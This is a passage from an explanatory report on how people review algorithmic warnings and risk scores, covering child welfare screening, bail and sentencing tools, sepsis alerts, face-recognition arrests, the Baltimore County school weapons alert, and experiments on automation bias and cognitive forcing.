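Neither of those studies could show what workers do with a wrong score, because nobody knew which scores were wrong. In Allegheny County, a fault made it possible to identify wrong scores. After the tool went live in August 2016, database queries sometimes returned zeros in place of a family's real history, so screeners saw scores that the model would not have given with the right data. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for referrals up to the end of 2017 and compared them with the scores screeners had seen. The county has since fixed the fault.

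At the time, the screen marked the highest-risk referrals as "mandatory" investigations, though a screener could dismiss one with a supervisor's approval. Staff investigated 66 percent of the referrals marked mandatory, and 57 percent of those marked mandatory because of the fault. They were better at compensating for scores that were too low. Among referrals shown with a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. There was no similar pattern for scores that were too high, except at the very top of the range.

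Staff would have investigated many of the wrongly marked families even without the tool, so the 57 percent overstates the rate of automation bias. Before the tool arrived, they investigated about 45 percent of all referrals and 58 percent of those that the model would have put in the highest group. If the rate for the wrongly marked families would have been somewhere between those two, the formula from the previous section gives a deference rate of roughly zero to 22 percent.

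Screeners may not have noticed the errors. They could still open the family's records, which were correct, and most had learned the job without a score. A screener who read the file and paid little attention to the score would have produced the same pattern as one who spotted the error. The recalculated scores also include some later information, such as a change in who the alleged abuser was. If an investigation uncovered that information, the screener who ordered it would look more perceptive than they were, although De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. Their main reservation is that more recently hired staff may not have the same habit of reading the file.

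Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied four years of Allegheny decisions. With workers deciding, the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 9 percentage points. It would have been 20 had the county followed the tool alone. In interviews, workers said that they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's weaknesses. A study by Katherine Rittenhouse and colleagues, cited by Haim and Vaithianathan, found that racial gaps in the county narrowed after the tool was introduced. These findings are compatible, since workers using a tool can produce smaller disparities than either would alone, as seems to have happened in Colorado.

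### Recommendations to judges

Research on courts is less encouraging. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this literature in *Man and machine* and conclude that decision aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Some individual effects are large, however, and the largest come from telling judges what to do.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a reform in Kentucky, where judges already had access to a prediction of whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. From June 2011, they also received a recommendation not to require money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The recommendation did not cover high-risk defendants, so they serve as the comparison group. Decisions without money bail rose by about 50 percent for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

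Not all of this was due to the recommendation, because the reform also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring. Albright estimated from earlier decisions that judges had been using the risk level in about 80 percent of cases. After accounting for the other 20 percent, the recommendation by itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent among defendants just below the high-risk line. It also affected decisions about people facing minor charges with no risk factors, for whom a "low risk" label would have given judges no new information.

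Albright's explanation is that judges who follow the recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it if a released defendant commits a crime. The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since judges may instead have taken the recommendation as what the state now wanted. Under either explanation, an agency that attaches advice to a score changes its staff's decisions even if the prediction stays the same.

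The effect can be stronger where officials have less independence. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that American immigration officers almost never overrode their risk tool's recommendation to detain someone. Albright cites research by David Hausman in which releases halved after the agency removed the tool's ability to recommend release, though the agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time. High acceptance rates in such offices may reflect obedience more than trust in the tool.

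Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, examined felony sentencing in Virginia, where a score determined whether the court received a recommendation to keep an offender out of prison. Judges were free to reject the recommendation. Offenders just above and just below the cut-off had nearly the same risk, so comparing their sentences shows the recommendation's effect. Judges changed their sentences in response, but they rejected 57 percent of the recommendations for leniency and 27 percent of those against it. Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment.

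This is partly because judges tended to be lenient with young offenders, whom the tool rated as high risk. That leniency is a mistake if the aim is to prevent crime, but not if a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same offence. A researcher who scores judges only on reoffending will count it as an error either way.

Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl (2012) studied Maryland cases in which someone had made an arithmetic error in calculating the recommended sentence, and found that these errors affected the sentences judges gave. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' account of the study, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient towards violent offenders and to discount those that were mistakenly harsh. Allegheny's screeners, by contrast, corrected scores that were too low more reliably than scores that were too high.

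### Overrides that do worse than the algorithm

To evaluate an override, researchers must know what would have happened if the official had followed the advice. In bail cases this is often impossible, because no one can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed court if released. Researchers must also separate a judge's skill from strictness, because a judge who detains nearly everyone will see little misconduct even if their judgment is poor.

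*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) compares judges' release decisions with an algorithm's risk scores in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 144 of them (18 percent) miss court or are arrested again. The fair comparison is with the 800 defendants who had the lowest risk scores. If 125 of those (15.6 percent) would have missed court or been arrested again, the judge's departures from the score made outcomes worse.

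Some of the 800 defendants with the lowest scores were in jail, so how they would have behaved if released is unknown. But the city assigns cases to judges more or less at random, and a more lenient judge will have released people much like them. Angelova and colleagues could therefore estimate what the jailed defendants would have done from how misconduct rises between the strictest judges and the most lenient. Without this estimate, the data were compatible with anything from 0 to 98 percent of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

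On average, judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at their own release rate, while the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

Better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so a court could not have distinguished them by monitoring override rates. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic characteristics such as race. The worse judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing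 the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. They were more likely than the better judges to have worked in law enforcement, but they were not less experienced.

These results are the best field evidence that human discretion can be harmful. The method suits this setting because bail judges there may consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who predicts it less accurately does the legal task less well. The same calculation would be unfair to a sentencing judge or a child welfare supervisor, who must consider more than a forecast.

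Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues arranged for a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, to receive a risk assessment in randomly selected bail cases. The latest analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), tests whether the judge demanded cash bail from all the defendants who would otherwise have got into trouble, and only from them. Seeing the assessment did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the assessment, or with a large language model, would have made them less accurate.

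The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Wisconsin trial had a single judge, who may have been as good as the top 10 percent of judges in the other city. It also compared the judge's decisions with those the tool would have produced at its own level of strictness. Angelova and colleagues held strictness constant, so a tool that ranked defendants well but was too strict or too lenient would look better in their study than in Wisconsin.

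### Why the results differ

To override a risk score well, people need useful information that the score leaves out, but having that information is far from enough. The Colorado teams always had it, because the model's inputs did not include the allegation they had just heard. Bail judges also see facts that the algorithm does not use, but most of them apparently used those facts badly.

Grimon and Mills suggest that it helps if people know what went into the score. The workers in their trial understood that it summarised the family's past, and supervisors still remembered this correctly at the end. But the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study were also trained on their tool and had a list of the factors it used. It may matter more that the information was clearly divided in Colorado, where the score covered the family's past and the caller's report covered the present. A judge looking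 at a defendant's criminal record sees much of what the algorithm has already counted, and can easily count it twice.

Team discussion is another plausible reason, since a worker who wants to dismiss a family has to persuade four colleagues. Larger teams in Colorado showed somewhat greater gains in equity, though workers weren't assigned to teams at random. Haim and Vaithianathan expect team review to protect against automation bias too. But the county they studied also used teams, and the tool had little effect there, so discussion can't be the whole explanation.

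The Colorado workers faced no penalty for ignoring the score, but elected judges must consider how voters will react. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants shortly before a contested election, and returned to their usual behavior soon afterward. Misconduct hardly changed, so the added scrutiny made judges follow the algorithm more without noticeably improving their decisions.

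The choice of outcome can by itself reverse a study's result. The staff in Haim and Vaithianathan's study did worse than the score when judged by later removals, while the Colorado staff did no worse than the score when judged by hospital visits. Removals partly reflect the agency's own practices, so hospital records are a better test of whether children are safer, although they miss neglect that never leads to a hospital visit.

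No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so an agency can copy the whole Colorado arrangement with some confidence but has little basis for using the score without the team.

### Investigations are not removals

All the favourable evidence concerns decisions to investigate. A mistaken investigation puts a family through a distressing visit, but the investigator may then discover the mistake. Most investigations in Allegheny end this way: De-Arteaga and colleagues report that 56 percent of investigated referrals led neither to a new case nor to a link with an existing one after the tool arrived, an improvement from 63 percent before. An agency can accept that rate for visits, but not for removing children.

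The trials provide almost no direct evidence about removals. About 2 percent of the children in Colorado entered foster care during the trial, so Grimon and Mills had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting even a 15 percent change, and they detected none. In Haim and Vaithianathan's county, removals within 75 days were more common when a team had consulted the score (0.36 percent, or roughly 16 children) than when it had not (0.13 percent, or roughly 10 children), but the groups had not been made comparable.

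The task also changes between choosing which families to visit and deciding whether to remove a child. A county that can visit only 30 percent of families has to rank them, and a score can help with that. A court deciding on removal has no quota and must judge whether each child's case meets the legal test. By then an investigator has been inside the home and knows far more than the database contains. A score that helps a team choose which families to visit could add nothing at that point, or distract from better evidence. Haim and Vaithianathan cite two studies of tools that agencies use after the decision to investigate, which found mixed effects on poorer families and no clear reduction in later reports of maltreatment.

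The closest evidence on child removal hearings is still Trail's survey of lawyers and judges. Studies of real decisions to detain or imprison people cover bail, sentencing and immigration detention. In the bail studies, one judge's decisions did not become more accurate when the judge saw a risk score, and most judges who departed from the scores did worse than if they had followed them.

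## How a confirmation step is built into a warning pipeline

An agency that wants people to check a model's warnings has to decide how many warnings they get, what they see, and what happens when nobody responds. It also has to make sure that the action depends on their answer. Mistakes in these choices can send armed police to a boy eating crisps, even when the reviewers are careful.

### Matching the warnings to the reviewers

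In the earlier example, a child welfare agency's model gives 650 warnings a year, of which 160 are right. If a proper review takes three hours, including a phone call to someone who knows the child, the agency needs 1,950 hours of reviewing a year, more than one full-time employee can work. It can hire more people or raise the cut-off. At the stricter cut-off from the same example, the model gives about 100 warnings, which take about 300 hours to review, but it catches only 80 real cases instead of 160. The agency may be tempted to keep all 650 warnings and shorten the reviews, but this unintentionally raises the deference rate.

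In *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, Nahimana and Gaba (2026) treat investigators' capacity as the main limit on any monitoring system. They tested models on synthetic transactions, of which about one in a thousand was laundering. With the cut-off set so that about nine in ten alerts would be right, one model raised 72 alerts among 1.43 million transactions, and 64 were correct. Investigators could study 72 alerts properly. But if laundering was as common in the test period as in the whole dataset, the model missed about 95 percent of it, so a regulator using that cut-off would need another way to find the rest.

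People who have seen many false or repeated alerts stop responding to them. This alert fatigue leads to under-reliance. Staff at one major American health system acknowledged only 13 percent of the alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, which attributes this to workload as well as the model. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, cite other systems where clinicians responded to between 6 and 45 percent of alerts. A physician they interviewed called an older alert "irritating" because it kept prompting for the same blood test, even after the physician had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis. Dismissing an alert should therefore silence it until new information arrives.

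Reviewers also have less capacity late in a shift. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, describes a four-week trial of an AI assistant in an emergency department. Each extra hour on shift cut the odds that a physician would open the program by 28 percent. At that rate, a physician who opened it for 60 percent of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29 percent four hours later. Bad advice probably doesn't explain the decline, since experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate. Child welfare staff may not be free to ignore a program as these physicians were, but an agency should still set its cut-off by what reviewers can manage in their last hour.

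Some warnings will still go unanswered. If the software acts when the time runs out, the warning triggers the action without human confirmation. If the warning expires, a real danger may go unnoticed. For a legal transfer, the better rule is that an unanswered warning never authorises the action, but goes to a second named person and then to a supervisor.

### What the reviewer sees

The evidence packet is the material sent with the warning. For a child welfare referral, it should contain the caller's full account, the dated records behind the score, a note of what the score predicts and which records are missing, and anything that suggests the child is safe. If software assembles the packet only from the factors that raised the score, it will leave out evidence against the warning.

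Giving reviewers more information with an alert isn't necessarily better. Henry and colleagues studied the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis model from Johns Hopkins University. Its screen listed the measurements behind each alert and starred the most important ones, but clinicians had little time to explore such features. Most could not explain how the model differed from the simple rule it had replaced, but they still used it.

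The clinicians relied instead on examining the patient. One emergency physician said, "[The system] can't help you with what it can't see." A confirmation step needs a source of information that the model did not use. In child welfare, this might be a call to the child's teacher or a home visit. The agency should name the source in advance, or a busy reviewer will count looking at the database again as a check.

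A doctor who gets an alert before there is anything to examine can only trust it or ignore it. After clinicians complained about alerts they could not verify, the TREWS developers made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, even though this meant somewhat less warning time.

A model's score can also depend on the reviewer's own judgment. Epic's sepsis model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87 percent of cases. This fell to 63 percent when the model used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53 percent when it used only data from before they ordered a blood culture. Much of the score apparently reflected what doctors already thought, so a doctor who suspects sepsis, orders a culture and then sees a high score may mistake it for an independent second opinion.

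### Recording the decision and carrying it out

The reviewer then needs at least three options: confirm the warning, dismiss it, or pause it until a particular fact arrives. TREWS offered all three. Without a pause option, a reviewer who is waiting for a call back has to guess whether to confirm or dismiss. The pause needs an expiry time, because otherwise reviewers can use it to dismiss a case without taking responsibility.

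Accepting a recommendation should take the same effort as rejecting it, which was not the case in the Home Office's immigration software. Either decision should require a reason that another person can check, such as "the teacher said at 10.40 that the child's aunt has moved in and is cooking for him", and not just "high score, long history".

Separate permissions make the recorded decision a requirement for action. The scoring program's account should be able to add a case to the review queue but not to issue orders, stop payments or contact a court. The system that carries out transfers should refuse any request that lacks a named reviewer's decision on that case. Similarly, the TREWS page let clinicians order treatment only if their job allowed it. If Michigan's MiDAS had lacked permission to send requests to the tax authorities, it could still have produced thousands of false findings,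 but a person would have had to act to take each refund.

Staff can defeat this arrangement by sharing logins or by approving cases in batches, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, so the system should require a separate decision for each case. Emergencies need a bypass. Someone who was not involved should review each use of it the next working day, because a department under pressure will otherwise classify most of its cases as emergencies.

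### Notice, delay and appeal

A notice gives the person affected a chance to supply a fact everyone else has missed. It has to arrive before the transfer and state which records the agency relied on, what it intends to do and when. If the person does not reply, the agency has learned nothing about the case. It should try another address or a phone call before going further, rather than treat silence as an admission, as MiDAS did.

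The delay after the notice should leave time for the person to answer and for someone to read the answer. A fixed 14-day delay achieves little if the answer sits in a separate filing system, as faxed forms did in Michigan. When waiting could cause serious harm, the agency can use a short, reversible hold, followed immediately by a full review.

The person who hears an appeal should not be the one who approved the original action, and should be able to suspend that action while deciding. They should also look at the evidence before they read the first reviewer's reasons. When an appeal succeeds, the agency has to correct the mistaken record in the database, or the next run of the model may flag the same family again. It also has to count reversals by cause, because otherwise it may miss a faulty rule until hundreds of people have appealed.

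The log has to cover messages as well as decisions, recording who received the warning, who opened it, who cancelled it and who learned of the cancellation. It helps investigators afterwards, but to prevent a mistake, the person about to act must also see the warning's current status.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and delaying antibiotics can be fatal. Sepsis warnings are well suited to a confirmation step because the patient is nearby and a needless dose of antibiotics usually does much less harm than a missed case.

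Over two years in five hospitals, TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters and raised 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89 percent of these alerts, and for 73 percent within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in only 38 percent of the alerts they evaluated, so they were probably not clicking "confirm" by habit, although some may have dismissed real cases by habit. Henry and colleagues have an interest in the system's success, since their affiliations include Bayesian Health, which markets it.

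A companion study by Roy Adams and colleagues, also from 2022, examined 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to prompt or late confirmation, although *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a trial.

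The difference could therefore have other causes. Doctors probably confirm typical cases sooner than puzzling ones, and puzzling cases are harder to treat. A ward that answers alerts quickly may also have more nurses, who would improve survival with or without the software. The adjustment can only account for differences that appear in the records. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the comparison provides little evidence of whether the alerts themselves saved lives.

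*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, pooled 18 studies that compared deaths with and without an alert system and found a 19 percent lower risk of death with one. Hospitals often retrain staff when they install an alert, so part of the reduction may be due to the training.

Randomised trials are more convincing about speed. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes one with 598 emergency patients in which the software also notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Notifying the pharmacist may have helped, since the alert no longer depended on one busy doctor, but the trial tested the flag and the notification together, so its results don't separate their effects. In a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients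 who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1 to 68.4 percent, but the median time fell by only four minutes.

The largest trial, known as SCREEN, introduced sepsis alerts in random order across 45 wards in Saudi hospitals. Its protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, required both the bedside nurse and the physician to acknowledge each alert. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues reported in 2024 that, among about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15 percent lower with the alerts. The software used a simple bedside score based on breathing, blood pressure and mental state. A hospital may therefore gain more from ensuring that two people respond than from buying a more sophisticated model, though the trial did not test the acknowledgments separately.

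### Face-recognition leads

The human check in police face recognition is much easier to get wrong. An officer uploads a picture of an unknown suspect, often a frame from a security camera. The software converts the face into numbers, compares it with photographs in a database and returns the most similar people. It may return candidates even when the suspect isn't in the database. Many American departments therefore have a rule that a match is only an investigative lead and cannot justify an arrest without other evidence.

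The rule does not define what counts as other evidence. In 2019 facial recognition software matched Robert Williams's Michigan licence photograph to a blurred image of a man stealing watches from a Detroit shop. Police put his photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had not witnessed the theft and had seen only the footage that the software had used. She picked Williams, and officers arrested him at home in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

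Even an eyewitness identification is weaker evidence when facial recognition software chose the suspect, because the software has already searched a large database for people who look like the culprit. Suppose the software's top candidate is the culprit 30 percent of the time, and a witness picks the culprit out of a line-up 60 percent of the time. If the witness would pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10 percent of the time, an identification raises the probability of guilt from 30 to 72 percent. But if the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom the witness would pick 40 percent of the time, an identification raises it only to 39 percent.

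In September 2019, Detroit adopted a policy requiring a second examiner and a supervisor to also review each match. The extra reviews make careless errors less likely, but all three people compare the same two faces. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a face-recognition match and a line-up in which the victim picked her out. She was eight months pregnant, and according to her lawsuit, nothing in the victim's account or the video suggested that the woman involved was pregnant. An officer who went ahead despite that difference had visible evidence against the match, which the strict definition of automation bias requires.

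The city settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 for $300,000 and accepted stricter rules. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face-recognition result or a line-up that directly follows from one. Before holding a line-up, they need independent, reliable evidence linking the person to the crime, such as phone location data or a fingerprint. This rule is stronger than the old one because it specifies what kind of evidence is acceptable and requires officers to have it before the witness sees the photograph. The city also agreed to audit earlier cases in which officers had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

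Elsewhere, departments often have the general rule but no means of enforcing it. In January 2025 the Washington Post reported that 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people after a face-recognition match without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In some of the wrongful arrests, officers had not checked alibis. In New York, a victim picked Trevis Williams out of a photo line-up after a face-recognition search. Police arrested him in April 2025 although he was about eight inches taller than the man she had described.

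These cases show how officers bypass the check. They present the line-up as the evidence in the warrant application and leave out how they found the suspect. A judge can then approve the warrant without knowing that a lookalike search came first. A department could prevent this by requiring every application to disclose the search and list the independent evidence separately. The cases cannot show how often matches lead to wrongful arrests, because departments seldom publish the number of searches and many defendants never learn that police used the software.

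### The cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, police handcuffed and searched teenagers outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after software mistook one teenager's bag of Doritos for a gun. People had caught the error 17 minutes before the first officer arrived, though early coverage treated the incident mainly as a failure of recognition.

The county's schools use Omnilert, a program that searches security camera footage for objects resembling firearms. Its alerts pass through two human checks. Omnilert's own monitoring staff review them first, and *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that they filter out 96 percent of the flagged objects. The school district's safety staff then review the rest. They either validate an alert and notify the police or cancel it, after which nothing further should happen. Fewer than 1 percent of the alerts that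 reached the district required a call to the police, which is fewer than one in 2,500 of the original flags. Some alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so these figures do not give an exact false-positive rate.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline.

| Time | What happened | Status of the alert |
|---|---|---|
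| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert to the district | Awaiting review |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police representative look at it and cancel it | Cancelled |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct | Cancelled |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives | Cancelled |

Omnilert's staff had wrongly forwarded the image. The software had given it a 90 percent probability of showing a gun, according to the students' lawsuit. The district's reviewers still reached the right answer within two minutes.

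Police came anyway because the principal had also received the alert. The Baltimore Banner reported that the state's inspector general for education found the alert went to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal was supposed to receive it only for information, but opened the link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that doing this on a phone could cause someone to miss the cancellation message. The principal noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

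No later step depended on the alert's status. The school's officer called the precinct because it was after hours, and the officers who went to the school were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which sounded like it came from a witness rather than a cancelled software alert. The police department's own representative had helped to cancel the alert, but news of the cancellation did not reach the officers in time.

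The principal's mistake resembles weak automation bias, since contrary evidence was available but the principal did not see it before acting. Much of the blame still belongs to the design, which sent an alarming picture to someone with no role in reviewing it and made the correction easy to miss. The district then retrained staff. The inspector general also recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and having everyone use the Omnilert app instead of text messages. Investigators could not verify the original training because the district provided no attendance records.

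Four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials in November 2026. Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*, quotes their complaint that officials had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The district did have a protocol, and its reviewers followed it, so the more serious gap was in what happened after a cancellation. To address this, the students' lawyers propose in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* that the dispatch system log cancellations automatically, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone, and that officers learn when a call began with an AI alert. They would also require designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation.

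These measures need an exception, because a principal who sees a gun through the window must be able to call the police at once. The dispatcher could take a few seconds to ask whether the caller saw the weapon in person or only in an alert, and if it was only in an alert, check the alert's status.

Human review also cannot catch weapons that the software misses. Omnilert faces another lawsuit over a fatal shooting at a Nashville high school in January 2025, where its software allegedly failed to detect the gunman's pistol, leaving reviewers with no alert to confirm. Schools therefore still need staff who watch for danger without waiting for an alert.

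### Scores that may rank but not refuse

Some designers limit what even the highest score can do. In Nahimana and Gaba's proposal for Rwanda, scores fall into four bands that lead to different kinds of analyst review and can end in a report to the country's financial intelligence agency. The score supports an investigation but does not by itself restrict a customer's account. Any action against the account would need an explanation based on observable behaviour, such as that the customer's transfers sped up sixfold within an hour and then went to seven new recipients. An analyst can check this explanation against the transactions, and the customer can respond to it.

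*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) applies a similar limit to humanitarian aid. The model ranks households and "may build a queue for human review", but it may not reject anyone. A person sets the weights and makes each decision. Mistakes in ranking can leave out many eligible households. In Togo, a programme that used phone data to find the poorest households missed 53 percent of eligible ones in its rural evaluation.

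A ban on automatic rejection protects households less when money is short. If 10,000 households apply and the budget covers 3,000, reviewers who start at the top of the model's ranking may never reach the household ranked 9,000th. Nobody has rejected that household, so it may have no decision to appeal. The organisation could reduce this risk by having reviewers read a random sample from the bottom of the queue and by promising every household an answer by a set date. Nowak trained the model only on synthetic data and compared its scores with four real household surveys, but neither the training nor the comparison shows how reviewers would treat its ranking.

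### Loosening the review in stages

An agency may want to start with strict review and relax it as a system proves reliable. Utah began a pilot of this kind on 5 October 2026, as Becker's Hospital Review reported that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. An AI system from Nolla Health can prescribe acne medicine without a doctor's visit, from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a physician reviews only a weekly sample.

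Only the first stage is a confirmation step. From the 101st patient, the AI's output triggers the prescription, and a physician who disagrees can only correct the prescription later. This arrangement is easier to defend for a skin cream than for most legal transfers, because any harm from the cream is usually mild and the patient can stop using it.

If a physician finds no errors in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate is probably below about 3 percent, and after 500 without an error it is probably below 0.6 percent (both are upper limits at 95 percent confidence). These figures assume that the physician notices every error. If automation bias causes the physician to catch only one error in five, the true rate could be almost 15 percent even when the physician finds no errors in 100 prescriptions. Before relaxing review, an agency should therefore find out how many errors its reviewers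 catch, for instance by having a second physician assess some of the same patients without seeing the AI's choice.

Weekly samples are better at detecting a sudden failure than a small, steady one. Suppose the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and catches every error among them. If a software update raises the error rate to 10 percent, the first week's sample has an 88 percent chance of including an error. If the rate is 1 percent, the first error will take, on average, between five and six weeks to appear. Rare but serious side effects may never appear in the sample, so patients also need a simple way to report them.

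An agency that has relaxed human review should be able to tighten it again. It can decide in advance how many errors will bring back the requirement that staff approve each case, and it can restart the count when the developer changes the model or the system begins serving a different group of patients. Without such a rule, staff who have moved on to other work will be reluctant to return to checking.

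Reaching a set number of cases would be a poor reason to relax review of child removals, because a county may never learn whether a child it removed would have been safe at home. By contrast, a patient whose rash gets worse will probably complain within weeks.

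## Tests of methods for making reviewers check

Even when a confirmation step gives reviewers the time and evidence to check a warning, they can accept it without thinking. Researchers have tried to prevent this in several ways, including hiding the model's advice at first and planting errors. Most of these methods made people accept wrong advice less often in at least one experiment. Some also made them accept correct advice less often, so whether those methods are worthwhile depends on how often the advice is correct.

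Suppose a tool is right 80 percent of the time and reviewers choose between two answers. A method for making them check the tool's advice lowers their acceptance of wrong advice from 50 to 30 percent, and of right advice from 90 to 85 percent. Over 100 cases, it prevents four errors and causes four others, so the total number of errors stays the same.

The same kind of remedy can be worthwhile if most warnings are false. In the earlier example, 160 of the model's 650 warnings were right. If reviewers became more sceptical and their confirmation rate fell by ten percentage points for both true and false warnings, they would prevent 49 wrongful transfers and miss 16 more real cases. If a wrongful transfer is four times as bad as a miss, that is a large improvement, even though the reviewers would be no better at telling true warnings from false ones.

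### Judging the case first

Cognitive forcing means designing software so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. Usually, reviewers must record their own judgment before they see the model's prediction. They then notice when the two differ, and have a view of their own to defend.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known early test, with 199 American online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting alternative. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong because they overlooked the main source of carbohydrates. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

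When the AI was wrong, participants picked the right ingredient to remove 8 percent of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, 27 percent of the time with cognitive forcing, and 49 percent of the time without any AI. Cognitive forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions. The three versions of cognitive forcing did not differ significantly.

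Across all meals, however, participants were right 57 percent of the time with forcing and 56 percent without it. A 19-point gain on a quarter of the meals should have raised overall accuracy by almost five points, so accuracy must have fallen by about five points on the meals where the AI was right.

People who liked and trusted the system more also did worse when it was wrong, so an agency that asks its staff which version of a tool they prefer may choose the one that misleads them most. The benefit was also uneven. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking improved from 2 to 11 percent on the complete answer, which included the best replacement. The others rose from 3 to 6 percent, which could have been chance.

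*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) found a similar trade-off with language models in a larger experiment. The 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities from images. They answered alone before seeing a language model's advice, which came with one of three interventions or none. The interventions reduced over-reliance, but participants also made less use of good advice.

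The most relevant test for professionals is the heart-sound trial mentioned earlier. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recordings as normal or abnormal. The paper describes them as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Half saw the AI's classification before listening. The other half classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer, and could then change their own.

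The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation. But they lowered its accuracy during the session, from 90 percent on the first ten recordings to 60 percent, then 50 percent and finally zero. In the last block they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. By then the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were still agreeing with it 42 percent of the time. Only six of the 48 (12.5 percent) mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether they had noticed any changes, 37.5 percent said they had.

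Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help. In the last block, the group that judged first was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the group that saw the AI's answer first. This is evidence against a large benefit, but it does not establish that judging first is harmful, because each group had only 24 people and the gap is less than twice its standard error.

Participants' answers before seeing the AI's did not get significantly worse, so many people had the right answer and then abandoned it. Their confidence in those first answers fell over the session, sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who disagreed with a supposedly 96 percent accurate system doubted themselves instead of the system. If so, a child welfare office that tells its staff how well a model did in validation may make them less likely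 to notice when the model starts to fail.

The results may differ partly because some participants could settle a disagreement with the AI and others couldn't. Someone who saw rice on the plate and an AI suggestion that ignored it could tell which was right, but a doctor who heard a murmur and saw the word "normal" could only listen again. The order in which people see information also seems to matter. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which both physicians and lay people deferred more when the AI's recommendation came first. But making an independent judgment first is of little use if the reviewer can't settle the disagreement that follows.

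A first judgment is still worth recording because it lets the agency measure deference. Making one may also help staff keep their skills, though the trial did not measure this. The extra step makes every case take longer.

### Warnings about error

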